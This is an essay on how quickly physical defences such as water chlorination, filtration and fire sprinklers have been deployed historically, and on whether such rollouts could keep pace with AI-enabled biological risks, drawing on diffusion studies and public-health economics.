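# How Fast Physical Defences Have Been Deployed, and Whether They Could Keep Pace with AI

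## What counts as deployed, and how rollout time is measured

A physical defence is equipment, a structure or a supply that reduces physical harm, such as chlorinated drinking water, fire sprinklers, ventilation systems, stockpiled masks or bomb shelters. A software update can reach millions of machines overnight, but a sprinkler protects nobody until it has been made, installed and kept supplied with water. Societies have taken from a few months to about a century to deploy such defences at scale.

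That range has begun to matter to people who study artificial intelligence, because some of them expect AI systems to make serious attacks easier within a few years, especially biological attacks. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in the *International AI Safety Report*, which over 100 experts helped to prepare, that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 after tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. The proposed responses include building societal resilience, which means a society's ability to resist, absorb, recover from and adapt to shocks. Some of the examples they list are physical, such as stockpiles of vaccines, antibiotics and medical equipment. The question is whether people can make these things and put them where they can be used before the dangerous capabilities spread.

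A capability timeline is a forecast of when AI systems will be able to do a particular task, such as coach a beginner through a difficult laboratory procedure. Forecasters disagree a good deal, and Bengio and colleagues think it plausible that progress up to 2030 will slow, hold its pace or accelerate dramatically. An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, the numbers that turn an input into an output, anyone can download and run. A company that keeps its parameters private can monitor how people use the model and block some requests. Once it publishes them, users can remove the safeguards, and nobody can recall the copies. Bengio and colleagues estimate that the best open models are less than a year behind the best closed ones. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between seeing that a capability is coming and its becoming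 widely available. Judging whether a defence can be deployed within that buffer requires a consistent way of measuring how long deployment takes.

### Coverage, and when the clock starts

Coverage is the share of the people, buildings or supply at risk that a defence protects at a given date. Rollout time is the number of years from a stated starting point to a stated level of coverage. The starting point is first working use unless otherwise stated. Much of the disagreement about how fast a technology spread arises because people define these terms differently.

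Rollout time depends on whether the count starts at invention or at first practical use. Grubler (1995), the working paper *Time for a Change*, uses nuclear power to separate the two. Enrico Fermi's reactor in Chicago demonstrated a controlled chain reaction in 1942, and the Shippingport power station in Pennsylvania started up fifteen years later. American reactors took more than thirty years from then, or more than forty-five from the invention, to supply some 20 percent of the country's electricity. Grubler (1996), the published version, puts the typical span between invention and first practical application at fifteen to forty years, based on an analysis of several hundred major innovations.

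Getting from a prototype to even a small share of the market can take longer still. According to *Diffusion of clean technologies*, a chapter from WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency, nuclear power in France went from prototype to 1 percent of its market within 20 years, while solar panels took more than 50 years and direct reduction, a method of making iron, took 60. Measuring rollout from 1 percent coverage leaves out all of those years. Measuring from a public decision, such as a law or a vote of funds, usually gives a shorter time too, since governments tend to act on things that already work somewhere.

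The choice of denominator matters just as much. Cars went from 10 to 90 percent of American road vehicles, including horse-drawn carriages, in 12 years, but took about 60 years to make the same rise as a share of American passenger travel (Grubler, Nakicenovic and Victor, 1999, *Dynamics of energy technologies and global change*). Cars could easily replace horses, but rebuilding the country's roads and settlements around them was slow. For defences, the denominator is usually cities, buildings or people. Counting cities gives a town of 3,000 the same weight as New York, so if large cities act first, the count will understate how many people are protected.

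### Six stages of deployment

Between an idea and a protected population lie six deployment stages: proof that it works, authorisation, finance, manufacture, installation and upkeep.

Proving that a technology works takes time, and most attempts fail. In the nineteenth century, American inventors took out more than a thousand patents on devices to stop wood-burning locomotives from throwing sparks, which set fire to forests and settlements. Grubler calls the search futile. The problem went away only when diesel and electric engines replaced steam. Wilson (2012), in *Historical Diffusion and Growth of Energy Technologies*, cautions against rushing this stage by pushing for big jumps in unit size before people have experimented with small units.

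Authorisation takes officials' time and political attention but few materials, so it seems the easiest stage to shorten. It is also when opponents can object, which Grubler considers partly useful because opposition eliminates some bad technologies and forces improvements in others. Finance requires somebody willing to pay before any harm has happened. Bengio and colleagues point out that the benefits of resilience spread across society, so each party tends to invest too little.

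Manufacturing takes factories, materials and skilled workers, and it gets cheaper with practice. Grubler and colleagues estimate that costs fall 20 to 40 percent with each doubling of cumulative output while a technology serves niche markets, and 10 to 30 percent once it spreads widely. In surge production, manufacturers increase output rapidly during an emergency and try to do this learning within months.

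Installation requires labour on site and access to the site. Its speed depends a good deal on whether the defence is retrofitted to existing buildings and equipment or goes only into new ones. If it goes only into new ones, the pace is set by stock turnover, the replacement of old buildings or equipment by new. Catalytic converters, which clean car exhaust, went from 10 to 90 percent of the American car fleet in 12 years. Grubler attributes this to cars lasting about ten to twelve years. Buildings last far longer, so a defence that goes only into new buildings would spread more slowly. Upkeep, the last stage, requires a little of every resource used in the earlier stages and never ends.

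Some of these stages can overlap. A buyer who accepts the risk of loss can order factories before the trials end, and regulators can read results as they come in. Early installations often supply part of the proof, since makers and users learn from the first real sites. Each unit must still be made before it can be installed, but the first thousand filters can go in while the next ten thousand are on the production line. A programme can therefore take much less time than its stages would take one after another. Overlapping them leads to waste if the product turns out not to work.

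### The adoption curve

Coverage tends to climb slowly, then quickly, then slowly again as the last holdouts come in. On a graph this makes a stretched S, and researchers usually describe it with the logistic curve:

coverage = 1/(1 + e^(−k(t − t0)))

Here t is the date, t0 is the midpoint, when coverage is 50 percent, and k sets how steep the climb is. The standard summary of speed is the 10-to-90 time, the years a defence takes to go from 10 to 90 percent coverage. If c is coverage, the formula gives c/(1 − c) = e^(k(t − t0)), so t = t0 + ln(c/(1 − c))/k. The ratio c/(1 − c) is 1/9 at 10 percent coverage and 9 at 90 percent, so the two dates are (ln 9)/k before and after the midpoint. The 10-to-90 time is therefore 2(ln 9)/k, or about 4.39/k.

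The same algebra converts rollout times between studies that use different endpoints. Going from 1 to 50 percent takes 4.60/k, nearly the same as the 4.39/k it takes to go from 10 to 90 percent. Going from 1 to 99 percent takes 9.19/k, a little over twice as long as going from 10 to 90 percent.

Suppose engineers demonstrate a device that cleans the air in public buildings in year 0. The first building runs one in year 10, parliament makes it compulsory in year 20, and the share of buildings with the device follows the curve with k = 0.2 and a midpoint in year 40. The 10-to-90 time is 22 years, from year 29 to year 51. The time to 90 percent coverage is 51, 41 or 31 years, depending on whether it is counted from the invention, first working use or the law. When the law passes, fewer than 2 percent of buildings have the device. If the largest tenth of buildings hold half of the people and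 get their devices first, coverage in year 29 is 10 percent of buildings but 50 percent of people.

Real rollouts are less smooth. Kulmer et al. (2019) cite work by Sood and Tellis, who found that several technologies went through a series of S-curves with pauses between them. The bigger problem for forecasters is that they can't pin down the timescale of a logistic curve until the data run past its midpoint, as *Integrated assessment modelling as a positive science* (2017) explains. Early on, a technology that will spread to everyone can look like one that will stay in a small niche. The curve is therefore good for describing finished rollouts but poor at predicting those that have just begun, as the rollout of a new defence would have.

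### How long technologies have taken

Grubler and colleagues collected 265 cases of technical, economic and social change in the United States. The 10-to-90 time was under 30 years in half of them and under 50 in about three quarters. The mean was 41 years, raised by some very slow cases. Infrastructure is at the slow end of the range. The figures below are theirs, except those for canals, railways, roads and catalytic converters, which come from Grubler's 1996 essay.

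| Technology in the United States | 10-to-90 time (years) |
|---|---|
| Surfaced roads | 64 |
| Railways | 55 |
| Electricity in homes | 44 |
| Canals | 31 |
| Radio in households | 25 |
| Air conditioning in cars | 18 |
| Colour television replacing black-and-white | 15 |
| Catalytic converters in the car fleet | 12 |
| Detergent replacing soap | 9 |

Grubler and colleagues name four factors that determine how fast a technology spreads. A big advantage over what people already use speeds it up, while large scale, a need for new infrastructure and dependence on other technologies slow it down. For example, radio needed homes with electricity or batteries, while detergent only needed shops to sell it.

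*Drivers of technology diffusion speed in countries* (Greene, Gidden and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study, gives a similar central figure. It began with 5,990 national records of 130 technologies and kept the 1,750 that fitted the curve well enough. The median k was 0.16, which makes a 10-to-90 time of 27.5 years. Products that individuals adopt spread fastest, while products that are complex, long-lived or need customising for each user spread more slowly. By those traits, masks should spread quickly and ventilation systems, which engineers have to fit to each building, should spread slowly.

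But individual buyers seem to adopt technologies faster mostly because the units they buy are small and cheap. When Greene and colleagues compared technologies of equal unit size, individuals were slower than firms. Wilson, Grubler and colleagues (2020), in *Granular Technologies to Accelerate Decarbonization*, likewise found that energy technologies with a lower cost per unit spread faster, but unit cost accounted for only 22 percent of the variation. Cars, which are cheap compared with a power station, were the slowest in their comparison. In Greene and colleagues' study, no combination of technology and country traits explained more than 32 percent of the variation. A device's size and complexity therefore don't closely predict how long its rollout will take.

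Grubler and colleagues hold that replacing an existing product is faster than introducing a new kind of service, and give colour television as the example. Greene and colleagues found the opposite in their larger sample. Many defences are replacements, such as a better filter in an existing duct, so it would be useful to know who is right.

Whether adoption is speeding up is also debatable. Greene and colleagues report median 10-to-90 times of 44 years for the oldest technology in their data, from 1743, and 7.2 years for the newest, from 2011. In *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, Fink, Menéndez and Raffo (2026) found that, across 31 technologies in 139 countries, the lag before adoption fell from 50 years for technologies from before 1950 to 15 years for those from after 2000. *The Internet as Quantitative Social Science Platform* (2017) reports that the internet took an average of 16.1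 years to go from 1 to 99 percent within a country, equivalent to a 10-to-90 time of under 8 years.

Grubler, in a set of lecture slides, calls acceleration "more myth than reality". On this view, the internet spread quickly because it used existing infrastructure, and it had been a military and academic network for 25 years before anyone sold access to it. The data also give reason for doubt, because a technology that reached the market in 2011 can show a nearly complete curve today only if it spread quickly, so slower technologies of the same age are probably missing. Some acceleration is likely real, particularly for small consumer goods, but the fall from 44 years to 7 almost certainly overstates it. Little of it would carry over to a defence that has to be installed in walls.

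### What the historical record leaves out

Every figure above describes something that spread. Grubler remarks that an honest history of innovation "would consist mostly of nonstarters", and the spark arresters, despite their thousand patents, appear in no table of diffusion times. Lists of past defences have the same bias, because people write histories of the water systems and shelters that got built, while an abandoned scheme may leave only a budget line. The median of 27.5 years therefore covers only technologies that succeeded and doesn't measure the odds of success.

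Greene and colleagues measure from 10 to 90 percent of the level each technology finally reached, so one that stalled at a third of households can still count as fast. For example, cars took about 30 years to spread in Europe and 60 in the United States, but they were levelling off at around 70 percent of passenger travel in Europe, compared with more than 90 percent at the American peak.

The record is also skewed towards the United States. All 265 of the older cases are American, and the United States has data for 120 of the 130 technologies in the newer set, while 42 technologies have data for only one country. Detailed histories of physical defences are mostly American and British. Countries that adopt a technology later usually go faster because they copy what others have worked out, so American times may overstate how long they would take. When a defence is new everywhere, no country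 can copy another, and the slower times of the pioneers are the better comparison. However, most of these technologies spread through ordinary buying and selling, and a government in an emergency can pay to speed up deployment in ways that households buying radios did not.

Coverage can overstate protection. Sprinklers with the valve shut and stockpiled masks with perished straps both count towards coverage. It can also understate protection, because a defence that stops an infection from spreading protects people who do not have the defence themselves. Bengio and colleagues found little concrete evidence on how well most resilience measures work against harms from AI. How much protection would be enough is also unsettled. Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues (2025), in *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*, proposed the depth of medical stockpiles as one measure of a country's ability to cope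 with a chemical or biological attack. When they tried their method on Australia, their main difficulty was that no one had defined how much preparation is adequate.

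## Treating the whole supply at one point: chlorinated and filtered water

Chlorinated drinking water spread across North America in about ten years. One city was using it permanently in 1908, and more than a thousand cities and towns were using it by 1918. The median 10-to-90 time in Greene and colleagues' data was 27.5 years. Chlorination went faster largely because engineers could install it at a single point where all of a city's water passed. Existing pipes, which had taken most of a century to lay, then carried the treated water to every tap.

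### One dose for a whole city

People catch typhoid fever mainly by drinking water that contains the waste of someone who has it. Many nineteenth-century cities emptied their sewers into the rivers and lakes that supplied their drinking water, and the water pipes then carried the bacteria into every connected house. Operators can add a little chlorine before the water enters the mains, which kills most of the bacteria on the way to the tap. This protects everyone who drinks tap water, even people who don't know it is treated.

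Chlorinating a city's water takes only a small amount of chemical. Jersey City, New Jersey, used about 40 million gallons of water a day. Its plant started with 36 pounds of bleaching powder per million gallons and was down to 5 pounds by April 1909, according to *Chlorination of Water* (Race, 1918), a handbook by Ottawa's city bacteriologist. At the lower dose, 200 pounds of powder a day treated the whole supply, which would cost a little over three dollars at the 1914 price.

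Choosing the dose is the hard part. Organic matter uses up chlorine, so a dirty river needs more than a clear lake. The dose must be high enough to kill the bacteria without giving the water a taste. According to Race, the gap between an adequate dose and one that caused complaints was often less than 25 percent for the Great Lakes and many filtered supplies. Operators could check their work quickly, because starch and potassium iodide turn blue in water that still contains free chlorine, and laboratories could count bacteria before and after treatment. At Philadelphia's Torresdale plant in 1915, chlorine cut the share of ten-millilitre samples containing gut bacteria from 66 to 5 percent.

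Treatment at one point also means that one failure exposes everybody. Upkeep was cheap, but the process needed continual supervision. In New York, the share of available chlorine that workers got out of the powder and into the water once fell from 95 percent to 85 and then 75 percent over three successive weeks, until a chemist complained. In Chicago, treatment stopped in December 1912 when the solution began to freeze.

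### Trials, a lawsuit and a ruling

Chemists had known of chlorine since 1774 and had used it as a disinfectant since about 1800. But nobody had a good reason to put it in drinking water until bacteriologists showed that germs in water cause disease, and they identified the typhoid bacillus only in 1880. Early uses in drinking water were emergency measures or experiments. In 1897 Sims Woodhead disinfected the mains at Maidstone, in England, after a typhoid epidemic. Engineers tested chlorine on the supply of Middelkerke, in Belgium, in 1902.

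The trial at Lincoln, England, in 1904–05 was more thorough. Floods had let typhoid bacteria into the town's reservoirs, filters and pipes, causing a severe epidemic. Alexander Houston, a physician, and his colleague McGowan treated the water with about one part per million of chlorine. The bacterial results were entirely satisfactory, but residents complained of a sickly taste and blamed the water for harming plants, fish and birds. Houston tested the claim about fish by hanging a cage of goldfish in the treated water, and found no support for it.

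The first permanent use of chlorination came out of a lawsuit, according to an essay by Edisson Aguilar Torres (2025) for Sabers en acció, an online history of science. In 1906 Jersey City sued the private company that supplied its water over high bacterial counts and breaches of contract. In May 1907 the court ordered the company to build sewers and sewage works for the towns in its watershed, which would have been very expensive. John Leal, a physician who advised the company, asked for time to try alternatives. He and a team of engineers built a plant to dose the water with chlorine and started it in September 1908. In his reports to the court he called it only "the works", and the city learned in 1909 that its residents had been drinking chlorinated water.

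Experts then argued in court over whether a city should treat polluted water or keep the pollution out. On 15 November 1910 the court approved permanent chlorination as safe, effective and cheap. Race quotes its finding that the device was "capable of rendering the water delivered in Jersey City pure and wholesome". Bacterial counts were enough for the court, which did not need a correct theory of how the device worked. Leal had testified that chlorine killed germs by releasing oxygen, while Race concluded from his later experiments that chlorine compounds poison them directly.

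Installation thus came two years before authorisation, which is possible only when someone is willing to take the legal risk. Other cities may have been waiting for the ruling. Race lists starting dates and before-and-after typhoid figures for twelve North American cities. Three, including Jersey City, started before the ruling, eight started in the thirteen months after it, and Ottawa followed in 1912. This is weak evidence, because the ruling did not bind the other cities and Race chose the cities for their typhoid records. But the timing is consistent with a public verdict on safety making it easier for city councils to agree.

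### Counting the cities, the water and the people

Race reports that plants in North America chlorinated over 800 million gallons a day in 1911 and over 3,000 million in 1918, in more than 1,000 cities and towns. Volume thus grew 3.75-fold in seven years, or about 21 percent a year, doubling every 3.7 years. Growth was faster at first. If Jersey City's 40 million gallons a day made up most of the total in late 1908, volume had risen about twentyfold by 1911.

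Growth after that was uneven. Later in the book, Race gives a second set of figures, with over 1,700 million gallons a day in 1913, about 2,000 million in 1915 and 4,000 million in January 1918. Using 4,000 million as the end point raises the average growth since 1911 to roughly 26 percent a year. He doesn't explain why the two totals differ, though 4,000 million is consistent with his earlier "over 3,000".

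Race put the number of people served in 1918 at over 40 million. He does not say that all of them lived in North America, and the count may include Londoners, since London was by then chlorinating practically its whole supply. Dividing 3,000 million gallons a day among 40 million people gives 75 gallons each, which is plausible for a city's homes and factories combined. According to the later *History of Drinking Water Treatment*, from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, "thousands" of American cities and towns followed Jersey City within a decade. Race's figure of just over 1,000 is probably better, because he was counting at the time.

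Coverage looks very different when counted by waterworks. *Public Health Efforts and the Decline in Urban Mortality* (Anderson, Charles and Rees, 2018) reports that all 25 of the large American cities studied were chlorinating by 1928. It also cites the historian Martin Melosi's finding that only a third of American waterworks used chlorine as late as 1939, because of problems with taste and smell. These findings can both be true because the places without chlorine were mostly small. An 1897 directory already listed 3,341 waterworks, so Race's thousand towns were at most about 30 percent of the total in 1918, but they served some 40,000 people each on average.

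*The Role of Public Health Improvements in Health Advances* (Cutler and Miller, 2004) dates the start of chlorination in 13 large cities. The second city started in 1911 and the twelfth in 1919, so adoption in this group took 8 years to go from 10 to 90 percent. The thirteenth, Memphis, drew on deep groundwater. Cutler and Miller list it as still unchlorinated in 1936, but Anderson and colleagues report that it was chlorinating by 1928.

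| What is counted | Coverage | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 13 large US cities | 12 by 1919 | Cutler and Miller |
| 25 large US cities | all by 1928 | Anderson and colleagues |
| Cities and towns in North America | over 1,000 in 1918 | Race |
| People drinking chlorinated water | over 40 million in 1918 | Race |
| All US waterworks | one-third in 1939 | Melosi, cited by Anderson and colleagues |

A city's date also depends on what counts as adoption. Race names Cincinnati and St. Louis among the early users in a passage about the years up to 1911. Cutler and Miller date them to 1918 and 1919, because they use the year in which most residents first benefited. In Chicago, engineers began with part of the city in 1912 and finished in 1917. These cities were quick if judged by first use, but some took most of a decade to reach most residents.

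### What made it fast

Historians give cost the most weight in explaining why cities adopted chlorination. Aguilar Torres found that it was the deciding factor in cities as different as London, Jersey City and Bogotá. Cutler and Miller estimate that chlorinating the water cost a big American city $150,000 to $200,000 a year in 2003 dollars. The average big-city water system was worth just under $300 million, also in 2003 dollars. A council could pay for chlorination out of its ordinary budget, without asking voters to approve a loan.

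Bleaching powder was also already in mass production. Charles Tennant had started making it near Glasgow in 1799 and sold it at $680 a ton the next year. By 1914 the North American price was about $33 a ton. Manufacturers there made 58,000 tons in 1909, mostly for other uses. Anderson and colleagues cite a typical dose of 8 to 16 pounds per million gallons. At that dose, treating 800 million gallons a day took between 1,200 and 2,300 tons a year, or 2 to 4 percent of the 1909 output, so water companies could buy what they needed without a surge in production.

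Waterworks depended on a traded chemical, and when the First World War almost stopped exports of bleach from Europe, its price per hundred pounds rose from $1.63 in 1914 to $6.56 in 1916. By then they could use chlorine gas instead. Major Darnall of the US Army Medical Corps had shown in 1910 that operators could feed the gas into water directly from steel cylinders, and firms were selling machines for the purpose from 1913. Wallace & Tiernan became the best-known supplier. A machine cost $400 to $1,200, and one machine could treat 60 million gallons a day while taking up little room. The machines mostly needed someone to change the cylinders, whereas bleach plants needed a chemist to test the solution.

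Liquid chlorine had no commercial use before 1913, but it treated about half of all chlorinated water in 1915 and seven-eighths in January 1918. This fits the view of Grubler and colleagues that replacing an existing product is faster than introducing a new service. Waterworks managers already had dosing points and permission, and were used to testing, so they only had to change supplier.

### Where people held out

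Many engineers and physicians disliked adding chemicals to drinking water because they thought pure water should come from a protected source. Taste was also a real problem. Trenton's water tasted extremely disagreeable in 1911 at 1.2 parts per million of chlorine, and Milwaukee's operators had to halve their dose in cold weather, when water takes up less chlorine. But some residents imagined the taste. Race tells of people complaining after an announcement that chlorination would begin, but before it had started. He also describes a mayor's party at a waterworks who asked for good river water with no chemical in it, drank what an assistant gave them with great relish, and then learned it was ordinary chlorinated tap water.

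German researchers resisted chlorination for a different reason. They wanted a treatment that would sterilise water almost instantly for travellers and troops, and they tested samples as large as a litre for any surviving germ. Chlorine at ordinary doses failed, so they considered it unreliable. A test that allows no survivors can fail a defence that removes nearly all of a hazard. By 1916, Race says, they seemed to have accepted that their standard was too strict.

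London's delay is the most striking, because Houston, who had run the Lincoln trial, was in charge of testing its water. He relied on storing river water in large reservoirs and then filtering it slowly through sand, and he thought of chemicals as a temporary measure. Ozone was the only germ-killer he considered free of any reasonable objection, but it was costly and hard to make, and few cities outside France adopted it. In the meantime, London used neither ozone nor chlorine. Houston changed his mind because of the price of coal, which the waterworks burned to pump Thames water up into the reservoirs at Staines. Pumping became prohibitively expensive during the war, and he agreed to chlorinate in May 1916, eleven years after the Lincoln trial began. The city finished the job within about a year.

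Bogotá had more urgent problems and less money. In 1907 the British engineering firm Pearson and Son proposed reservoirs and sand filters on the London model. Local doctors liked the plan, but the city could not afford it, and London banks, its main lenders, were reluctant to help. In 1917 a diplomatic cable described the success of liquid chlorine in Lima, and that August the council tried to buy chlorinators from Wallace & Tiernan. The head of the municipal water company asked for more information first, and the Colombian consul in New York took a year to send a favourable opinion. The argument then moved to the newspapers, where officials warned that repairs would have to be done in the United States and suggested ultraviolet light instead. It ended in 1920, after the 1918 influenza had led the national government to centralise control of the city's health institutions and the new national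 director of hygiene had backed chlorine.

In both cities the technology was ready and cheap well before anyone installed it. In London, a capable expert reconsidered the existing method only after its price rose. In Bogotá, a change in who could make the decision ended the deadlock.

### The slower layers underneath

Chlorination needed a piped supply. Philadelphia opened the first large municipal waterworks in the United States in 1801. According to Beach's *Water infrastructure and health in U.S. cities*, about half of the urban population lived in a city that had at least started building a waterworks by 1866, and nearly 95 percent lived in a city with one by 1900. If that rise followed the logistic curve, it would have taken about 51 years to go from 10 to 90 percent, close to the 55 years for American railways.

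Cities built waterworks to wash away filth and put out fires, not to stop typhoid, whose cause they didn't know for most of the period. In Philadelphia, a bucket brigade took 15 minutes to fill a fire engine before 1801, and afterwards a hose filled it in 90 seconds. Chlorination could spread quickly because the waterworks, which were the expensive part, already existed. A new defence may not spread as fast if its expensive part has yet to be built.

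Many households in cities with a waterworks were also not connected to it. In Baltimore and Boston, only 40 to 50 percent were connected in 1880. New York received clean water from the Croton Aqueduct in 1842, but many poor families kept using polluted wells because they did not think a connection was worth the price. Waterborne disease stayed high there until 1866, when it became clear that the city could fine property owners who did not connect. Beach also cites studies showing that neighbourhoods with large Black populations were among the last to get pipes.

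Cities had to borrow heavily to pay for all this. The Old Croton Aqueduct cost $1,053 per resident of New York in 2011 dollars. In the 1840s several states defaulted on their debts and then limited their own borrowing, which left local governments, funded by property taxes, to build public works. Many cities borrowed too much and defaulted after the financial panic of 1873, and states responded by imposing ceilings on city debt. Water was usually one of the few purposes for which a city could exceed its ceiling. Cutler and Miller argue that the ceilings reassured lenders, so that even the smallest cities could issue waterworks bonds at favourable rates. Beach thinks this still needs better evidence, since the interest rates behind it probably come only from Massachusetts, where cities could borrow more cheaply than anywhere else.

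Filtration took longer than chlorination even where the pipes existed, because slow and rapid filters both need land, capital and large-scale construction. In a slow sand filter, water seeps down through beds of sand, and a sticky film on the surface traps much of the bacteria. Rapid filters force the water through under pressure and use aluminium sulphate to help the film form.

Philadelphia had strong reasons to filter its water quickly. Typhoid killed more than 5,400 people there in the 1890s, and experiments begun in 1887 at Lawrence, Massachusetts, demonstrated what filters could do. The city council approved an experimental plant in 1892 during a cholera scare in Europe, but dropped it when the scare passed. A second attempt stalled when the cost estimate rose. In 1898 the council almost signed a fifty-year contract with a private company, but the deal collapsed after a councillor announced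 that he had been offered a bribe to vote for it. The next year 948 people died of typhoid, and the council agreed to a $12 million bond issue. According to the Encyclopedia of Greater Philadelphia's *Typhoid Fever and Filtered Water*, construction began in 1901 and lasted until the end of the decade, at a final cost of $26 million to $28 million. When typhoid broke out again in 1906, it mostly struck districts still waiting for filtered water.

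Philadelphia took about fourteen years after the Lawrence experiments to start building its filters, and nearly ten more to build them. Of the 25 cities in Anderson and colleagues' data, 17 were filtering their water by 1940. Chicago started only in 1947, about thirty years after it finished installing chlorination.

### How much good it did

Typhoid nearly disappeared from American cities between 1900 and 1930, and in that sense the rollout of clean water worked, but it is much harder to say how many lives each measure saved. Race reported that Jersey City's typhoid death rate fell by 55 percent after chlorination began in 1908. Beach found little sign that Jersey City did better than neighbouring Newark after that year. The larger drop had come in 1896, when Jersey City stopped drawing water from the polluted Passaic River and typhoid deaths fell by about 70 percent.

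Cutler and Miller applied this kind of comparison to 13 cities over the years 1900 to 1936. The method is called difference-in-differences: it compares the change in deaths in cities that have just adopted a measure with the change over the same years in cities that have not. Leaving out some controls, their equation was:

ln(death rate) = β1·filter + β2·chlorine + β3·(filter × chlorine) + city effects + year effects + city trends

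Here filter and chlorine equal 1 once a city has the technology and 0 before. For deaths from all causes, the estimates were −0.16 for β1, −0.02 for β2 and +0.05 for β3. These sum to −0.13, so a city with both technologies had about 13 percent fewer deaths. Total mortality in these cities fell by 30 percent over the period, so clean water accounted for 13/30, or 43 percent, of the decline. For infant mortality the share was 74 percent. The benefits were about 23 times the costs.

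The estimate depends on cities having adopted the measures at more or less arbitrary times. Cutler and Miller support this assumption with the example of Philadelphia, where a bribery scandal and an election influenced the date more than the death rate did. They also found no effect on deaths from cancer or diabetes, which cleaner water would not be expected to reduce.

The 43 percent is surprising because typhoid caused only 2.4 percent of deaths in 1900. For it to be right, clean water must have prevented many deaths from other diseases. Hiram Mills, an engineer in Lawrence, and J. J. Reincke, a health officer in Hamburg, had each noticed such an effect after their cities began filtering their water. In 1904 the engineer Allen Hazen compared cities that had improved their water with cities that had not, and found 3.03 fewer deaths per 1,000 people, of which typhoid explained only 0.71.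 That implies clean water prevented more than three other deaths for each typhoid death it prevented, though Hazen cautiously put the total at two or three times the typhoid deaths. Typhoid survivors often had lasting damage to the heart and other organs, which makes a multiplier of this kind believable.

Anderson, Charles and Rees (2022), in *Reexamining the Contribution of Public Health Efforts to the Decline*, reached a much lower figure. They studied 25 cities from 1900 to 1940 and added sewage treatment, new water sources and clean-milk rules to the comparison. They found that filtration reduced infant mortality by 11 to 12 percent, but found no contribution to the fall in mortality from chlorination or any of the other measures.

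Anderson and colleagues also found copying errors in the earlier data. Their online appendix shows, for example, that Cutler and Miller recorded 766 infant deaths in Chicago in 1931 instead of 2,992. In *Public Health Efforts and the US Mortality Transition*, a summary for the National Bureau of Economic Research, they report that correcting such errors cut the estimated effect of filtration on infant deaths by two-thirds. Using census population figures throughout halved its estimated effect on total deaths. On Beach's reading, this lowers clean water's share of the total decline to about 19 percent.

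Cutler and Miller (2022), in a comment published under the same title, accepted the copying errors and the smaller effect on infants. They revised their estimate of clean water's share of the total decline to 38 percent. They attributed much of the remaining gap to two choices: how to treat years when only part of a city had clean water, and which population estimates to divide by. Anderson and colleagues devoted their reply to the population estimates. That point is hard to settle because cities were growing fast and nobody counted residents between censuses.

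Beach is sympathetic to parts of both analyses but thinks that averaging across cities hides what happened. Usually one measure accounted for most of the improvement in a given city, but that measure varied from city to city. Filters made a large difference in Pittsburgh, while Cleveland had largely solved the problem by the time it built them. Eleven of the 17 cities that began filtering between 1900 and 1940 had already taken some other step since 1900, so an average effect of filtration mixes cities that badly needed it with cities that did not. One of Anderson and colleagues' own results also suggests a problem, because in the same model where filtration reduces infant deaths, chlorination raises them by 8 to 9 percent.

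The effect of chlorination is hard to measure partly because, as Cutler and Miller point out, it spread so quickly that there was little time when some cities had it and others did not. Most large cities also had filters by then, or soon would. A null result under those conditions is weak evidence that chlorine did nothing. The closest thing to an experiment was in Chicago in 1912, when officials chlorinated the water in one of four supply districts. Its raw water was slightly dirtier than that of the others, yet its usual autumn rise in typhoid compared well with theirs.

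Chlorine seems to have helped where the water was still dirty. Philadelphia's typhoid death rate averaged 18 per 100,000 in 1909–11, when the city filtered nearly all of its supply, and 7 in 1914–16, when it also chlorinated the water. Columbus, Ohio, saw no further drop after chlorination because its new filters had already ended the epidemic. Anderson and colleagues, in a study with Tianyi Wang, later found that chlorination reduced infant mortality among Black Americans by 9 percent and had no measurable effect among white Americans. They suggest that Black families may have lacked the means to boil or disinfect their water at home, so cheap treatment at the waterworks gave them protection that richer households already had.

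## Fitting protection building by building: automatic sprinklers

Waterworks engineers could protect a whole city by dosing its water at one point, but an automatic sprinkler protects only the space around it, so every building needs its own pipes and water supply, and an owner who agrees to pay for them. Owners of the insured textile mills of New England finished installing sprinklers in about twenty years, but most owners of other buildings never installed any. The main reason is that mill owners recovered the cost through lower insurance premiums and most other owners did not. In 2017–21, roughly 145 years after the first working system, only 11 percent of the structure fires reported in the United States were in places with sprinklers.

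### What each building needs

A sprinkler head is a valve on a water pipe near the ceiling, held shut against the water pressure by small pieces of metal soldered together. Dana (1919), in *Automatic Sprinkler Protection*, a handbook from the insurance trade, gives the usual solder as four parts bismuth, two parts lead and one part each of cadmium and tin, which melts at about 165°F (74°C). Hot air from a fire collects under the ceiling and melts the solder. The metal pieces fall away, the water forces the valve open, and a toothed plate scatters the stream over roughly 100 square feet of floor. Each head opens separately, so a small fire usually sets off only the heads near it. The main alternative to solder is a sealed glass bulb of liquid that bursts when heated, which makers began using in 1922, according to Incendia Consulting's *A History Of Sprinkler Development*.

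Sprinkler heads are a small part of the cost of a sprinkler system. In 1918 an extra head cost about $1, while equipping a whole building cost nearer $10 a head, with the rest going on pipes, labour and water supply. In 1888, the 5,609 heads at William Whiteley's London department store drew on the public mains, a high tank and a set of steam pumps, according to *The introduction to England of automatic fire sprinkler* (1923), a memoir by Wormald, the insurance surveyor who supervised the work. His rules called for at least two water supplies, in case one failed.

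Partial coverage is risky because nobody knows where a fire will start. Dana describes a fire that destroyed an entire sawmill in Berlin, New Hampshire, after starting at a water-wheel bearing in a dark, wet sub-basement that had no sprinklers. Installers also have to alter the building. They strip out or block hollow walls, where a fire can spread without reaching a sprinkler head, and close openings in floors, through which heat escapes. Engineers therefore have to plan each installation separately, and Greene and colleagues found that technologies needing such customisation spread slowly.

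### The mills and their insurers

From about 1852, mill owners in New England ran perforated pipes along the ceilings of their mills. Someone had to open a valve to release the water, and often nobody did so in time. At the Sagamore mill in Fall River, Massachusetts, in 1884, a fire reached the tower that housed the valves before anyone could turn them. Stewart Harrison, a London volunteer officer, had designed a good automatic sprinkler head in 1864, but he never patented it and it apparently never went on sale.

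Henry Parmelee, who owned a piano factory in New Haven, Connecticut, resented the premiums that insurers charged after the great fires in Chicago in 1871 and Boston in 1872, and looked for a form of protection that would justify a lower rate. He patented a complicated sprinkler head in 1874, installed a simpler one in his factory, and by 1875 had reduced it to a brass cap soldered over a nozzle. Contractors had installed about 200,000 Parmelee heads by around 1882. The firm's 1881 catalogue lists 214 plants, 140 of them in New England.

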